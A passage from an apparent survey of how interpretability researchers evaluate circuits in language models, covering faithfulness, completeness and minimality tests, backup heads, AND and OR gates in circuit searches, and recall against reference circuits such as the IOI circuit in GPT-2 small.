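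| Random subsets and whole groups removed | Model scores much higher than the circuit | Small gaps |
| Greedy search | Gaps about as large as the full circuit's | Gaps of up to 3.09 |

On faithfulness alone, the narrow circuit looks better, since it has half as many heads and matches the model more closely. But it stops matching as soon as heads are removed from both. For example, removing the name movers leaves the model with its backup heads, which the narrow circuit lacks.

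The full circuit handles that removal much better, but Wang and colleagues had used the same removal to choose the backup heads, so the improvement is not independent evidence that the circuit is complete. The greedy search tested combinations they had not used to build the circuit, and the 13 extra heads helped little on those.

The faithfulness figures are less reliable than the contrast in the second row. Miller and colleagues could reproduce the full circuit's 87% only by averaging the replacement values over about four prompts, and they suspect that such noisy averages push the model towards particular wrong answers. Wang and colleagues' minimality results also start from a score of 2.62 for the circuit with nothing removed, which would make the gap 0.94 instead of 0.46. The exact difference between 0.1 and 0.46 is therefore not very reliable.

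Variengien, one of the researchers who found the circuit, later checked it with causal scrubbing, a stricter test that resamples activations along particular paths. The result was below the 87%. He attributes the gap partly to resampling, which does more damage here than mean ablation, and partly to selecting paths instead of whole heads.

The figures of 0.1 and 3.09 come from the 2022 preprint. In the abstract of their 2023 conference paper, Wang and colleagues count 28 heads, not 26. Yao and Prakash (2024) repeat the gap of 0.46 in *Circuit Discovery*, their course notes on that paper.

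### Removing the circuit and testing what is left

A test that takes less compute removes the whole circuit and measures how well the rest of the model, called the complement, does the task. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, the complement should do badly. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) criticises how Wang and colleagues measure completeness and uses the complement's performance instead. Wu and Barez treat the same measurement as a test of whether the circuit is necessary, and pair it with the isolation test, which checks whether the circuit is sufficient.

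The complement test is the original criterion with K set to the whole circuit. Removing K from the circuit then leaves the empty circuit, so if the complement scores much higher than the empty circuit, the circuit is incomplete. In the invented model, removing the circuit {A, B} leaves C running and gives a score of 2.1, compared with 0.5 for the empty circuit.

A circuit can pass this test and still be incomplete. Suppose the invented model has no C, but a backup component, E, sends A the same signal as B whenever B is missing. E does not contribute directly to the answer.

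| Removed | Circuit {A, B} | Model | Incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B only | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Without A, the signal from E has no path to the output, so the complement fails at the task and {A, B} passes the complement test. But the circuit's prediction for removing B alone is off by 1.5. The test cannot detect any backup that depends on another part of the circuit.

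*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) distinguishes necessary circuits from complete ones. A circuit is necessary if removing it removes the behaviour. It is complete if it contains every parameter that affects the behaviour in at least one ablated version of the model. If a component E affects the behaviour once another component B is removed, a complete circuit must therefore include E.

The tests can also disagree in the opposite direction if researchers measure the complement by its accuracy. In the invented model, the constant 0.5 still favours the right answer after every component is removed, so the complement of even the complete circuit {A, B, C} would seem fully able to do the task. Comparing the complement with the empty circuit avoids this mistake.

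We may learn little about a circuit from a low score for its complement. Wu and Barez compared circuits from several search methods and found that the circuits differed clearly in faithfulness but their complements all scored badly. They point out that a circuit and its complement can both score low because neither has a combination of edges that works by itself.

### Minimality

A circuit that contained the entire model would pass every test so far. Minimality guards against this by requiring every component to matter. For each component v in the circuit, there must be some set K of other components in the circuit for which this score is high:

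minimality score = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

Removing a set K of other components first allows backup components to meet the minimality criterion. In the circuit {A, B, C}, removing C alone does not change the score. With A already removed, removing C lowers the score from 2.1 to 0.5, so C has a minimality score of 1.6.

Wang and colleagues found a suitable K for each of the 26 heads. The table shows some of them.

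| Head | Group | Removed beforehand | Circuit's score before | Circuit's score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Duplicate token | The other two duplicate token heads | 1.90 | 0.60 |
| 8.10 | S-inhibition | The other three S-inhibition heads | 1.01 | 0.24 |
| 9.9 | Name mover | Nothing | 2.62 | 2.26 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | The other two name movers | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | The other negative name mover | 3.27 | 4.07 |
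| 9.0 | Backup name mover | All name movers and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 |

Removing each head changed the score by at least 1% of the intact model's, but head 9.0 barely reached that level, and only after the researchers had removed most of the heads that write names. Removing 9.6, a name mover, raised the score slightly. The head still counts as needed because the formula ignores the direction of the change. Ignoring direction makes sense for negative name movers, which a circuit has to include to match the model, but it means that a large change doesn't show that a head does the job it is labeled with.

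*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* notes that this requirement is weak, since a head can count as necessary just because other heads have been removed. Its circuit was far from sparse. A set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin for the right label, and the circuit alone needed 189 heads to do better than the intact model.

### Statistical tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar requirements into tests that a circuit can pass or fail. They applied three strict tests:

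- For equivalence, the circuit and the model should each be about equally likely to score higher on a random prompt. The circuit fails if the data show that it beats the model on fewer than 40% or more than 60% of prompts.
- For independence, the complement's score on a prompt should carry no information about the intact model's score on that prompt.
- For minimality, removing an edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To estimate the effect of an irrelevant edge, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit and then remove one of the new edges. An edge is unnecessary if the data show that its effect does not exceed at least 90% of these.

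The tests covered two circuits in transformers compiled from known programs and four that researchers had found by hand. Of those four, the induction and docstring circuits are in very small transformers, and the other two are in GPT-2 small.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
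| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The failures are more informative than the passes. A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the test detects no difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests fail to detect a real one. The minimality failures were also substantial, since the researchers could remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

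None of these tests searches over subsets K, so none checks completeness in the original sense, and the minimality test can conflict with completeness. The minimality test removes one edge at a time and leaves the rest of the circuit in place. An edge from C to the output would then look unnecessary because C writes nothing while A is running, but the circuit needs C to predict what happens when A is removed. Some of the IOI circuit's apparently superfluous edges may belong to backups like C. Removing those edges would make the circuit smaller and leave it just as faithful, but it would be worse at predicting the effects of removing other components.

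Two looser tests compare a circuit with random sets of edges. In the first, the IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. In the second, removing any of the four hand-found circuits did more damage than removing the same number of random edges from the rest of the model. When the random edges could come from anywhere in the model, this held for all but the docstring circuit.

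Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by. On the IOI and greater-than tasks, removing the whole model did less damage than removing only the circuit when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts. This did not happen with zeros. Components that work against the answer could produce such a result. In the invented model with D, which writes −0.5, removing {A, B, C} leaves D and the constant, for a score of 0. Removing D as well raises the score to 0.5.

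### Objections to the definitions

Niels and Iván, in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, argue that the formal definitions of completeness and minimality do not always match what the words suggest. Their first objection is that the completeness criterion only involves removing components, although the obvious test for missing components is to add some.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) does this for off-by-one addition, where the model has to infer from examples that every sum should be one too high. The study's first circuit had a faithfulness of 78.4%. Adding each outside head in turn identified seven that changed the score by more than 1.5 points, six of which raised it. Faithfulness rose to 89% with those six in the circuit and was 82% with all seven. This is a practical way to find parts that are active in the intact model, but it would not find C, because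 adding C to {A, B} leaves the score at 2.5. Backups show up only after a removal, so the two procedures find different omissions.

Another objection is that completeness includes faithfulness. When K is empty, the incompleteness score equals the faithfulness gap, so an unfaithful circuit is automatically incomplete and the score adds nothing new. An alternative is to compare how much each removal lowers the circuit's score and the model's score, but Niels and Iván observe that this relative measure can accept clearly incomplete circuits. In the invented model, removing A lowers the score of the circuit {A} by 0.5 and the model's score by 0.4. These drops are close even though the circuit lacks both B and C. It seems better to keep the original definition and report the result for an empty K separately.

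Niels and Iván also question whether a circuit must include all its backups, and they call this a design decision with arguments on both sides. The answer depends on the purpose, as does the choice between direct and total effects. Idle backups matter for pruning but not for explaining the intact model.

The other main example is a model with three nodes whose outputs are added together. One node, the solver, does the task perfectly by itself. The second always outputs +1 and the third always outputs −1, so they cancel. Removing a node replaces its output with zero, and if only one of the constant nodes remains, the answer is completely wrong.

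The circuit made up of the solver and the +1 node gives the wrong answer where the model gives the right one, so it is incomplete if completeness tests whether a circuit predicts the model's output. Adding the −1 node would make it complete, but so would removing the +1 node, which makes "incomplete" an odd word if it means that something is missing.

The example is more damaging to minimality. All three nodes together count as a minimal circuit because removing any one of them ruins the answer, even though the solver alone would give the right answer. If a researcher treats the two constant nodes as a single unit, the same circuit is no longer minimal, so minimality depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. Niels and Iván suggest calculating minimality for every subset of the circuit instead of for single nodes. That would deal with the cancelling pair, but it would again require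 testing an enormous number of subsets. Hadad and colleagues' certified searches can rule out removable groups without trying each one, though so far only in small vision models.

The same three nodes show that a circuit can meet the completeness criterion even when pruning a single node outside it breaks the model. The solver alone is faithful, complete and minimal, and deleting both constant nodes is harmless, but deleting just one takes the model's score from 1 to 0. The criterion can't detect this because K contains only components of the circuit, and the faithfulness test removes everything outside the circuit at once. Bushnaq and colleagues' adversarial ablation would detect it, since it can remove one constant node and keep the other.

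## Why small faithful circuits leave out redundant parts

Most automated searches of the invented model would return the circuit {A, B} without the backup C, because they look for a small set of edges that reproduces the model's output. When either of two parts can do a job alone, keeping the second one adds an edge without bringing the circuit's output closer to the model's, so the search drops it.

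### AND, OR and additive gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* makes this argument precise by treating a circuit as a set of logic gates, each consisting of a component and the edges into it. An AND gate works only if all its inputs carry their clean values, while an OR gate works if at least one does. In an additive gate, each input contributes its own amount.

The study builds a small example of an AND gate, an OR gate and an additive gate. In each, a component receives x, the sum of what heads P and Q write. Both heads write 1 normally and 0 when corrupted, except that Q normally writes 1.5 in the additive gate. The AND gate outputs max(0, x − 1), the OR gate outputs min(x, 1), and the additive gate outputs x.

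| P | Q | AND | OR | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Clean | Corrupted | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | Clean | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Noising and denoising

Noising starts from the clean run, the top row of the table, and corrupts one input at a time. Denoising starts from the corrupted run, the bottom row, and restores one input at a time. The gate's output then changes as follows:

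| Change | AND | OR | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt P only | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Corrupt Q only | −1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Restore P only | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Restore Q only | 0 | +1 | +1.5 |

Noising misses both inputs of the OR gate because when one is corrupted, the other keeps the gate on. Denoising misses both inputs of the AND gate because when one is restored, the other is still corrupted and the gate stays off. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes the same asymmetry and suggests that AND structures can arise where one head depends on an earlier one, and OR structures where heads work in parallel, as redundant backup heads do.

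ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning all use noising by default, but they handle the OR gate differently. If ACDC corrupts P first, the output doesn't change, so ACDC drops P permanently. Corrupting Q then turns the gate off, so ACDC keeps Q. If it had started with Q, it would have kept P. Edge Pruning also keeps one of the two, and which one depends on the masks' starting values. EAP scores each edge with the other one intact, so it gives both a score of zero and can leave out the gate entirely.

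EAP-IG should do better on this example. With five blends, x takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the rest, so each input gets a score of −0.4.

Denoising can miss a backup like C. C writes 0 on the clean prompt because A is working, and copying that 0 into a corrupted run changes nothing. Restoring C's inputs while A stays corrupted would reveal C, because it would then write 1.6. An idle backup is therefore harder to find than an OR gate whose inputs are both active.

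### The conflict at a fixed size

Suppose a model adds the outputs of an AND gate and an OR gate, each with two inputs, and scores 2 on the clean prompt. The table compares three circuits that contain different subsets of the four input edges.

| Input edges in the circuit | Score of the circuit alone | Score of the model without the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Both AND inputs, one OR input | 2 | 1 |
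| One AND input, both OR inputs | 1 | 0 |
| All four | 2 | 0 |

In a model with an AND gate and an OR gate, each with two inputs, a circuit needs both AND inputs but only one OR input to match the model. If removing the circuit must destroy the behaviour, the circuit needs both OR inputs but only one AND input, because an AND gate turns off when it loses either input. A circuit with three input edges can meet either requirement but not both.

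The difference grows with the number of gates. In a model with 10 AND gates and 10 OR gates, each with three inputs, plus 20 additive edges, the smallest faithful circuit has 30 + 10 + 20 = 60 edges. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour also has 60 edges (10 + 30 + 20), but not the same 60. A circuit that meets both requirements needs all 80 edges.

Of the three circuits in the table, only the one with all four inputs also meets Wang and colleagues' original completeness criterion.

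The count covers only the edges into the gates. A circuit that included the two edges from the gates to the sum would also pass the removal test, no matter which inputs it left out, just as {A, B} passed without the backup E.

### Searching in both directions

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness* combines noising and denoising to recover both kinds of gate. Its version of ACDC adds the effect of corrupting an edge in the clean run to the effect of restoring it in the corrupted run, and drops the edge if the total is below the threshold. Its version of EAP adds the two gradient estimates, and its version of Edge Pruning trains one mask with noising and one with denoising, then averages them.

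They tested the combination on GPT-2 small with three tasks: IOI, greater-than, and a syntactic agreement task in which "Many girls insulted" should continue with "themselves". Each method produced circuits of 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 edges, so every comparison was between circuits of the same size.

Removing a two-direction circuit harmed the model's performance more than removing a noising circuit, as measured by both KL divergence and accuracy. The difference was largest for EAP. When run alone, two-direction circuits were about as faithful as noising circuits with ACDC and Edge Pruning. They were clearly more faithful with EAP, which is expected if EAP's noising scores miss whole OR gates. Circuits found by denoising alone were the least faithful. Because circuit size was fixed, the extra OR edges in the two-direction circuits must have replaced other edges, which apparently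 contributed little to faithfulness.

The researchers then labelled an edge AND if only the noising search had found it, OR if only the denoising search had, and additive if both had. Removing one AND edge into a component did about as much damage as removing two, whereas removing a second additive edge did further damage. Removing a single OR edge did little damage, but the labelling almost guarantees this, because the noising search would have found an edge that had a large effect when corrupted.

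In the IOI circuit, the inputs to an OR gate mostly came from heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND gates tended to combine heads with different roles. An induction head, for example, needed input from both a duplicate token head and a previous token head. This fits the idea that OR gates hold interchangeable parts. But the mix of gate types depended on the search method, so we can't use it to tell how much of GPT-2 small is redundant. ACDC found roughly equal numbers of all three types, while EAP and Edge Pruning found far fewer OR edges.

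Searching in both directions also made the results more repeatable. The researchers ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits disagreed. The table shows how much smaller that count was, on average, for the two-direction search on IOI.

| Circuit size | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 edges | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 edges | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
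| 5,000 edges | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

For Edge Pruning, the reduction is 8% to 10% of the circuit's size throughout. Fewer arbitrary choices between OR inputs would explain this, but averaging two separately trained masks probably also removes some randomness.

The researchers describe their contribution as largely theoretical. They say it is difficult to show directly that their circuits are better, because they are not significantly more faithful than existing ones. But faithfulness is a poor measure of the advantage, since including a second OR input does not change it. Comparing how well the two kinds of circuit predict the effects of removing individual parts would be more informative. The researchers suggest that if one task relies on an edge that must be removed for another, knowing that it is an OR edge would resolve the conflict, but they leave this use for future work. *Navigating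 by Old Maps* (2026), which concerns the further training of language models, has since adopted the combined search.

### Preemption and non-transitivity

Philosophers of causation have long discussed similar problems. Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that circuit searches rely on a counterfactual idea of cause, in which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first.

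Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without her throw, so by the counterfactual test her throw made no difference. This is called preemption, and Mueller gives backup heads as an example. If both rocks hit at the same moment, it is called overdetermination, which corresponds to the OR gate.

Mueller argues that ablating single components would find the working head but miss its backup. That is true only if the backup doesn't fully compensate. In the invented model, removing A still causes a drop of 0.4. If C wrote the full 2.0 in A's absence, removing A would cause no drop, and single ablations would miss both heads.

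It is unclear how often overdetermination occurs in language models. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown a case in a large model, and that parallel components usually add to one another's effects, so each can be detected alone.

Causal effects are not always transitive. An earlier component X can affect Y, and Y can affect the output, without X noticeably affecting the output. For example, a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards them, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. A search that keeps only components that affect the output can therefore leave out X, even if X is needed to explain what Y does.

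Mueller found a gap of this kind in a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a small open model. The circuit included a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no features leading into it. Mueller repeated the search using that feature's activation instead of the model's output as the target. The new graph contained features for particular numbers, which fed features for number sequences and then for increasing sequences. It also contained features for a citation format, which may be there only because of the prompts.

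Mueller recommends including some of these local causes when the aim is to understand how a model will generalise. For pruning or editing, he thinks the components that directly affect the output may be enough. But selecting components by their direct effects would leave out those like B.

### Circuits that barely overlap

A search that chooses arbitrarily between OR inputs can return different circuits for the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to make these circuits as different as possible. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges. Each circuit had to perform the task with all other edges set to zero, and the search also favoured circuits whose removal destroyed the behaviour.

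Two circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both scored the right name higher than the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, which is 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two combined. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. On eight other test sets, covering grammar and Python documentation, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, with accuracies from 91.3% to 100%.

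Most of this variety did not depend on the penalty. Twenty IOI searches with the penalty shared 11 edges, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one circuit. Twenty searches that differed only in their random starting values shared 20 edges, out of 6,560.

The circuits vary partly because the standard of success is lenient. A circuit only has to rank "Mary" above "John" on every prompt to score 100%. When Chen and colleagues trained Edge Pruning only to favour the right name, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6.4%, compared with 34% when they trained it to match the model's full output distribution.

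The most extreme circuit has just three edges, yet it gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 86.7% of IOI prompts. It runs from the token input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 10.7, and then to the output. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which normally lowers the right answer's logit in the intact model. The circuit probably gets the right answer by counting names. Zeroing the head's query and key inputs would make it attend equally to every position, and it would then lower the logit of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of the right answer, "Mary", which occurs once.

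On the full IOI task, Chen and colleagues could not find a circuit above 80% accuracy without these three edges. They argue that even these edges are not essential, because they could find accurate circuits without them after splitting the task into two sentence patterns. But the split makes the task easier. The right answer is always the first name in one pattern and the second in the other, so a circuit no longer has to detect which name occurs twice.

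### The existence argument

Chen and colleagues also try to prove that faithful circuits with little overlap must exist. They approximate a circuit's effect on the logits as a sum with one term per edge, then divide the range of possible sums into small cells. If there are more circuits of a given size than cells, at least two must fall in the same cell and produce nearly the same logits. With enough circuits per cell, two of them must also have few edges in common. Finally, a circuit whose logits are close enough to the model's gives the same answers.

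The last step does not follow from the others. Two circuits in the same cell agree with each other, but they may not agree with the model. If the model's logit difference is 3 and both circuits produce −1, they satisfy the counting argument and still give the wrong answer. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the circuits' logits are close to the model's, which is most of what has to be proved.

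The counting condition is also hard to meet. The proof treats each head and MLP block as a single edge, so GPT-2 small has 12 × 13 = 156 edges and at most about 6 × 10⁴⁵ circuits of any one size. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of prompts. Even a very coarse division into ten cells per prompt gives 10⁴⁶ cells with 46 prompts. There are then more cells than circuits of any one size, so the argument no longer guarantees that two circuits share a cell. The case for multiple circuits therefore depends on the experiments.

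### Rival explanations or one redundant mechanism

If the two IOI circuits were independent ways of doing the task, like the inputs to an OR gate, removing one should leave the other working. Removing the first leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing. Removing the second has almost the same effect.

Both circuits may depend on the 96 shared edges, or each may work only when the rest of the model is switched off. Removing only the 96 edges would help distinguish these possibilities. Chen and colleagues believe both circuits are active when the model runs normally, but their isolation tests don't establish this, as the three-edge circuit illustrates.

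*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests more directly whether circuits with different edges do different things. In its main task, copying, the prompt contains five random words, a target word and ten more words, then repeats the first five, and the model should continue with the target. The researchers drew the words from one of four bands of frequency in the training data, or from a mixture. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions on each of five Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

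In the largest model, circuits from the same band overlapped by 38.5% on average, and circuits from different bands by 36.6%. Although the circuits differed, each did as well on prompts from another run on the same band as on its own. The edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in this model. Adding the edges found in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model but the smallest. The circuits therefore have much more in common than the edges shared by all of them suggest, and Chen and colleagues' count of 11 shared edges may understate similarity in the same way.

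The circuits also differ more in their connections than in their components. When the researchers took the edges common to all five conditions and restored all the other outgoing edges of the same components, accuracy in the largest model rose by 85 percentage points. For an engineer who plans to delete whole heads, the circuits are more alike than a comparison of their edges would indicate.

To check that their method could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or using a memorised table. In six of the models, ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and the table on MLP blocks. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated runs on the same rule. The parts specific to one rule did not help with the other.

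For copying, the different circuits each seem to capture part of one redundant mechanism. The IOI evidence is less clear because Chen and colleagues deliberately made their circuits differ, but the removal results are evidence against two independent mechanisms there too. In either case, if an edge is missing from one circuit, that is weak evidence that the edge can be deleted safely.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends running a search several times and keeping the edges that most runs select, which identifies the stable part of a circuit. For pruning, it may be safer to keep every edge that at least one run selects, since different runs may keep different inputs to the same OR gate. This would still miss a backup like C if C stayed idle in every run.

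## Measuring recall against a known circuit

A completeness test has to search through many possible removals for one that the circuit predicts badly. If researchers already have a trusted circuit for the same task, they can simply compare the two lists of parts. With C for the discovered circuit and R for the trusted one, the reference:

recall = |C ∩ R| / |R|

precision = |C ∩ R| / |C|

Recall is the share of the reference circuit that the search found, and precision is the share of the search's findings that belong to the reference circuit. Both can be measured over nodes or edges, and the results can differ. Suppose the reference circuit is a chain of three heads, with four edges running from the input through each head to the output. A search that finds every head but misses the edge between the first two has a node recall of 100% and an edge recall of 75%, even though the missing edge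 breaks the chain.

### Recall on the IOI circuit

In GPT-2 small, the five heads with the strongest direct effect on the IOI answer are the three name movers and the two negative name movers. All five belong to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues published, so a circuit made of these five has perfect precision and a recall of 5/26, or 19%. The eight backup heads also act directly on the output, but mostly after the name movers are knocked out. Adding them brings recall to 13/26.

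| Circuit | Heads | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest direct effects | 5 | 100% | 19% |
| Strongest direct effects plus backups | 13 | 100% | 50% |
| Wang and colleagues' narrow circuit | 13 | 100% | 50% |
| One ACDC run | 9 | 100% | 35% |

The thirteen heads still missing from the second circuit are the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers, and the three groups that supply them with information. Lowering the cutoff for direct effects does not reliably find them, because nine of the thirteen work at earlier words and so have no direct effect.

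The second and third circuits have identical scores but share only the three name movers. The third, narrow circuit has all four S-inhibition heads and no backups, and it closely matches the intact model when run alone. Nobody seems to have published the same test for the second circuit, but it would probably do badly, since nothing in it gives the name movers information about which name occurs twice. Recall counts every head equally, so it can't distinguish these two omissions, but reporting it separately for each group of heads would show the difference.

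The last row comes from Conmy and colleagues. With a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC kept nine heads, including name movers and S-inhibition heads. At the much lower threshold needed to find the negative name movers, it also kept previous token heads and several heads outside the published circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11. On the greater-than task, the 68 edges ACDC kept were likewise all in the hand-found circuit, but the version of that circuit used for scoring has 262 edges, so recall was at most 26%.

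### Sweeping the threshold

A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall, so one pair of scores is not enough to compare methods. Conmy and colleagues treat the search as a classifier that labels each edge as in or out of the circuit. They run it at many thresholds and plot recall against the false-positive rate, which is the share of edges outside the reference that the search keeps. This plot is an ROC curve, usually summarized by the area under it. For a method that ranks every edge, the area is the probability that a randomly chosen reference edge ranks above a randomly chosen other edge. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5.

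ACDC doesn't produce a single ranking, because each threshold requires a new search. Conmy and colleagues therefore join the best points with steps, assuming the worst possible results at the thresholds in between. This can reduce the area under the curve to well below 0.5.

A search can have a high area under the ROC curve but poor precision, because few edges belong to the reference circuit. In one graph of GPT-2 small, the IOI reference has 1,041 of 32,923 edges. A search with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would keep 833 reference edges and 1,594 others, for a precision of 34%.

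### Scores against hand-found circuits in 2023

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with their adaptations of two older methods. Subnetwork probing learns a mask over components, and head importance scoring uses gradients to rank them. The table gives the areas for edges when replacement values come from corrupted prompts.

| Task | ACDC, KL divergence | ACDC, task's own metric | Subnetwork probing, KL divergence | Head importance, KL divergence |
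|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.805 |

ACDC performed best on all three tasks when the metric was KL divergence. It did worse than both other methods when the metric was logit difference on IOI or probability difference on greater-than, so the choice of metric affected the results more than the choice of method.

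Later that year, Syed and colleagues reported that EAP had a larger area than ACDC on two of the same three tasks, while ACDC with KL divergence won on the third. They also grouped EAP's scores on IOI by the head that each edge leaves. Scores for edges from name movers and negative name movers were clearly to one side of zero, while those for edges from S-inhibition, induction, duplicate token and previous token heads were centred on zero. This fits the later finding by Gu and colleagues that a strict EAP cutoff drops some S-inhibition heads.

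The docstring result, the highest in the table, shows that recall can be a poor measure of whether a circuit works. The reference has 37 edges, and ACDC found a very similar circuit with 34. When Conmy and colleagues ran each circuit alone, the average logit difference was −1.6 for the reference and −1.7 for ACDC's circuit, compared with 0.48 for the full model, so both circuits favoured the wrong answer on average. An ACDC circuit with 98 edges scored 0.32, much closer to the model, but its precision against the reference could be at most 37/98, or 38%.

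### Overlap and faithfulness

For each of nine tasks, Hanna and colleagues took the smallest circuit they had found in GPT-2 small with a faithfulness of at least 85%. They ran each circuit on the other tasks and compared its faithfulness on each task with its overlap with that task's own circuit. Overlap is again the number of parts the two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

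Across all pairs, the overlap between two circuits correlated strongly with their faithfulness on each other's tasks (0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges). Much of this correlation comes from the extremes, since circuits with almost nothing in common rarely work on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones usually do. In the middle of the range, overlap predicted faithfulness poorly. The circuits for naming a word's category and for naming a capital's country had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. The circuits for two variants of greater-than had a similar overlap, 0.64, and each worked well on the other's task.

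Part of the problem is that overlap is the same in both directions. If a circuit of 58 nodes lies entirely inside one of 100, their overlap is 0.58 either way, even though only the smaller circuit is missing nodes that the other has. Hanna and colleagues note that the category circuit was much larger than the others. Recall would show this difference, but it would not address the other cause they identify, which is that some parts of a circuit matter far more than others. The edge from the token input to the first MLP block is often crucial, yet it counts the same as each of the hundreds of other edges. They suggest weighting each edge by its importance, which would require researchers to publish edge scores with their circuits.

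In the invented model, the reference circuit is {A, B, C}, where B steers A and C is A's backup. The circuit {A, B} scores 2.5 on its own, the same as the model, and {A, C} scores 1.0, yet both have a recall of 67%. Recall therefore doesn't measure how well a circuit reproduces the model's score, but leaving C out of {A, B} does lower its recall, while its faithfulness is unaffected.

This is why Hanna and colleagues suggest that overlap with a hand-found circuit is closer to a measure of completeness than of faithfulness, provided the hand-found circuit is itself complete. Even then, they don't consider it a good measure, because a test of completeness should ideally work without a reference circuit, which most tasks don't have.

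### Circuits known by construction

Researchers can avoid relying on hand-found circuits by building a model around a circuit they have chosen. The simplest way is to compile a short program into transformer weights with a tool such as Tracr. The circuit is then known exactly, but the model is unlike a trained one. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero, and that it never stores several features in overlapping directions, which trained models are thought to do.

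Their alternative is to train a transformer to follow a known circuit. They pair each component of the circuit with a component of a new transformer, leaving some of the transformer's components unpaired, and then train it on three objectives:

1. The transformer should give the right answers on ordinary inputs.
2. If a circuit component and its partner both receive their activations from a different input, the circuit and the transformer should still give the same output.
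3. If an unpaired component receives its activation from a different input, the output should not change.

The third objective is their addition to an existing training method, which had let components outside the intended circuit perform part of the computation. The collection has 86 such models, 85 built from compiled programs and one from a simplified IOI circuit. Their weights are distributed much more like those of normally trained models, and the effects of ablating what ACDC rejects are also more like those in normally trained models.

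On 16 of these models, ACDC and EAP-IG recovered the circuits about equally well and plain EAP did poorly, although EAP had beaten ACDC on most of the hand-found circuits. Gupta and colleagues found that the models had very small gradients, perhaps because they were trained to perfect accuracy on the second and third objectives. EAP's failure may therefore be partly due to how the models were trained. Gupta and colleagues describe the benchmark as a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that fails on such simple models won't give faithful results on the largest ones. The small gradients are a reason to doubt that inference for EAP.

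Most mistakes on these circuits are omissions, which lower recall. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested CircuitLasso, which finds edges by predicting each component's activation from earlier ones, without ablating anything. At the settings they used, missed edges made up 81% of CircuitLasso's errors on the benchmark, 75% of EAP-IG's and 72% of EAP's. These shares depend partly on the cutoff, since a looser one would miss fewer edges and add more wrong ones.

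Mueller and colleagues trained their own IOI model in the style of InterpBench. On this model, one version of EAP-IG had an area of 0.81, and EAP with corrupted values had 0.73. Exact patching of each edge had only 0.28, below the 0.44 of a random ranking, although its circuits had matched the model's behaviour most closely on IOI in GPT-2 small. Both the model and the measure differ between the two results, so we can't tell which caused the reversal. Exact patching's smaller sample of prompts may also have contributed.

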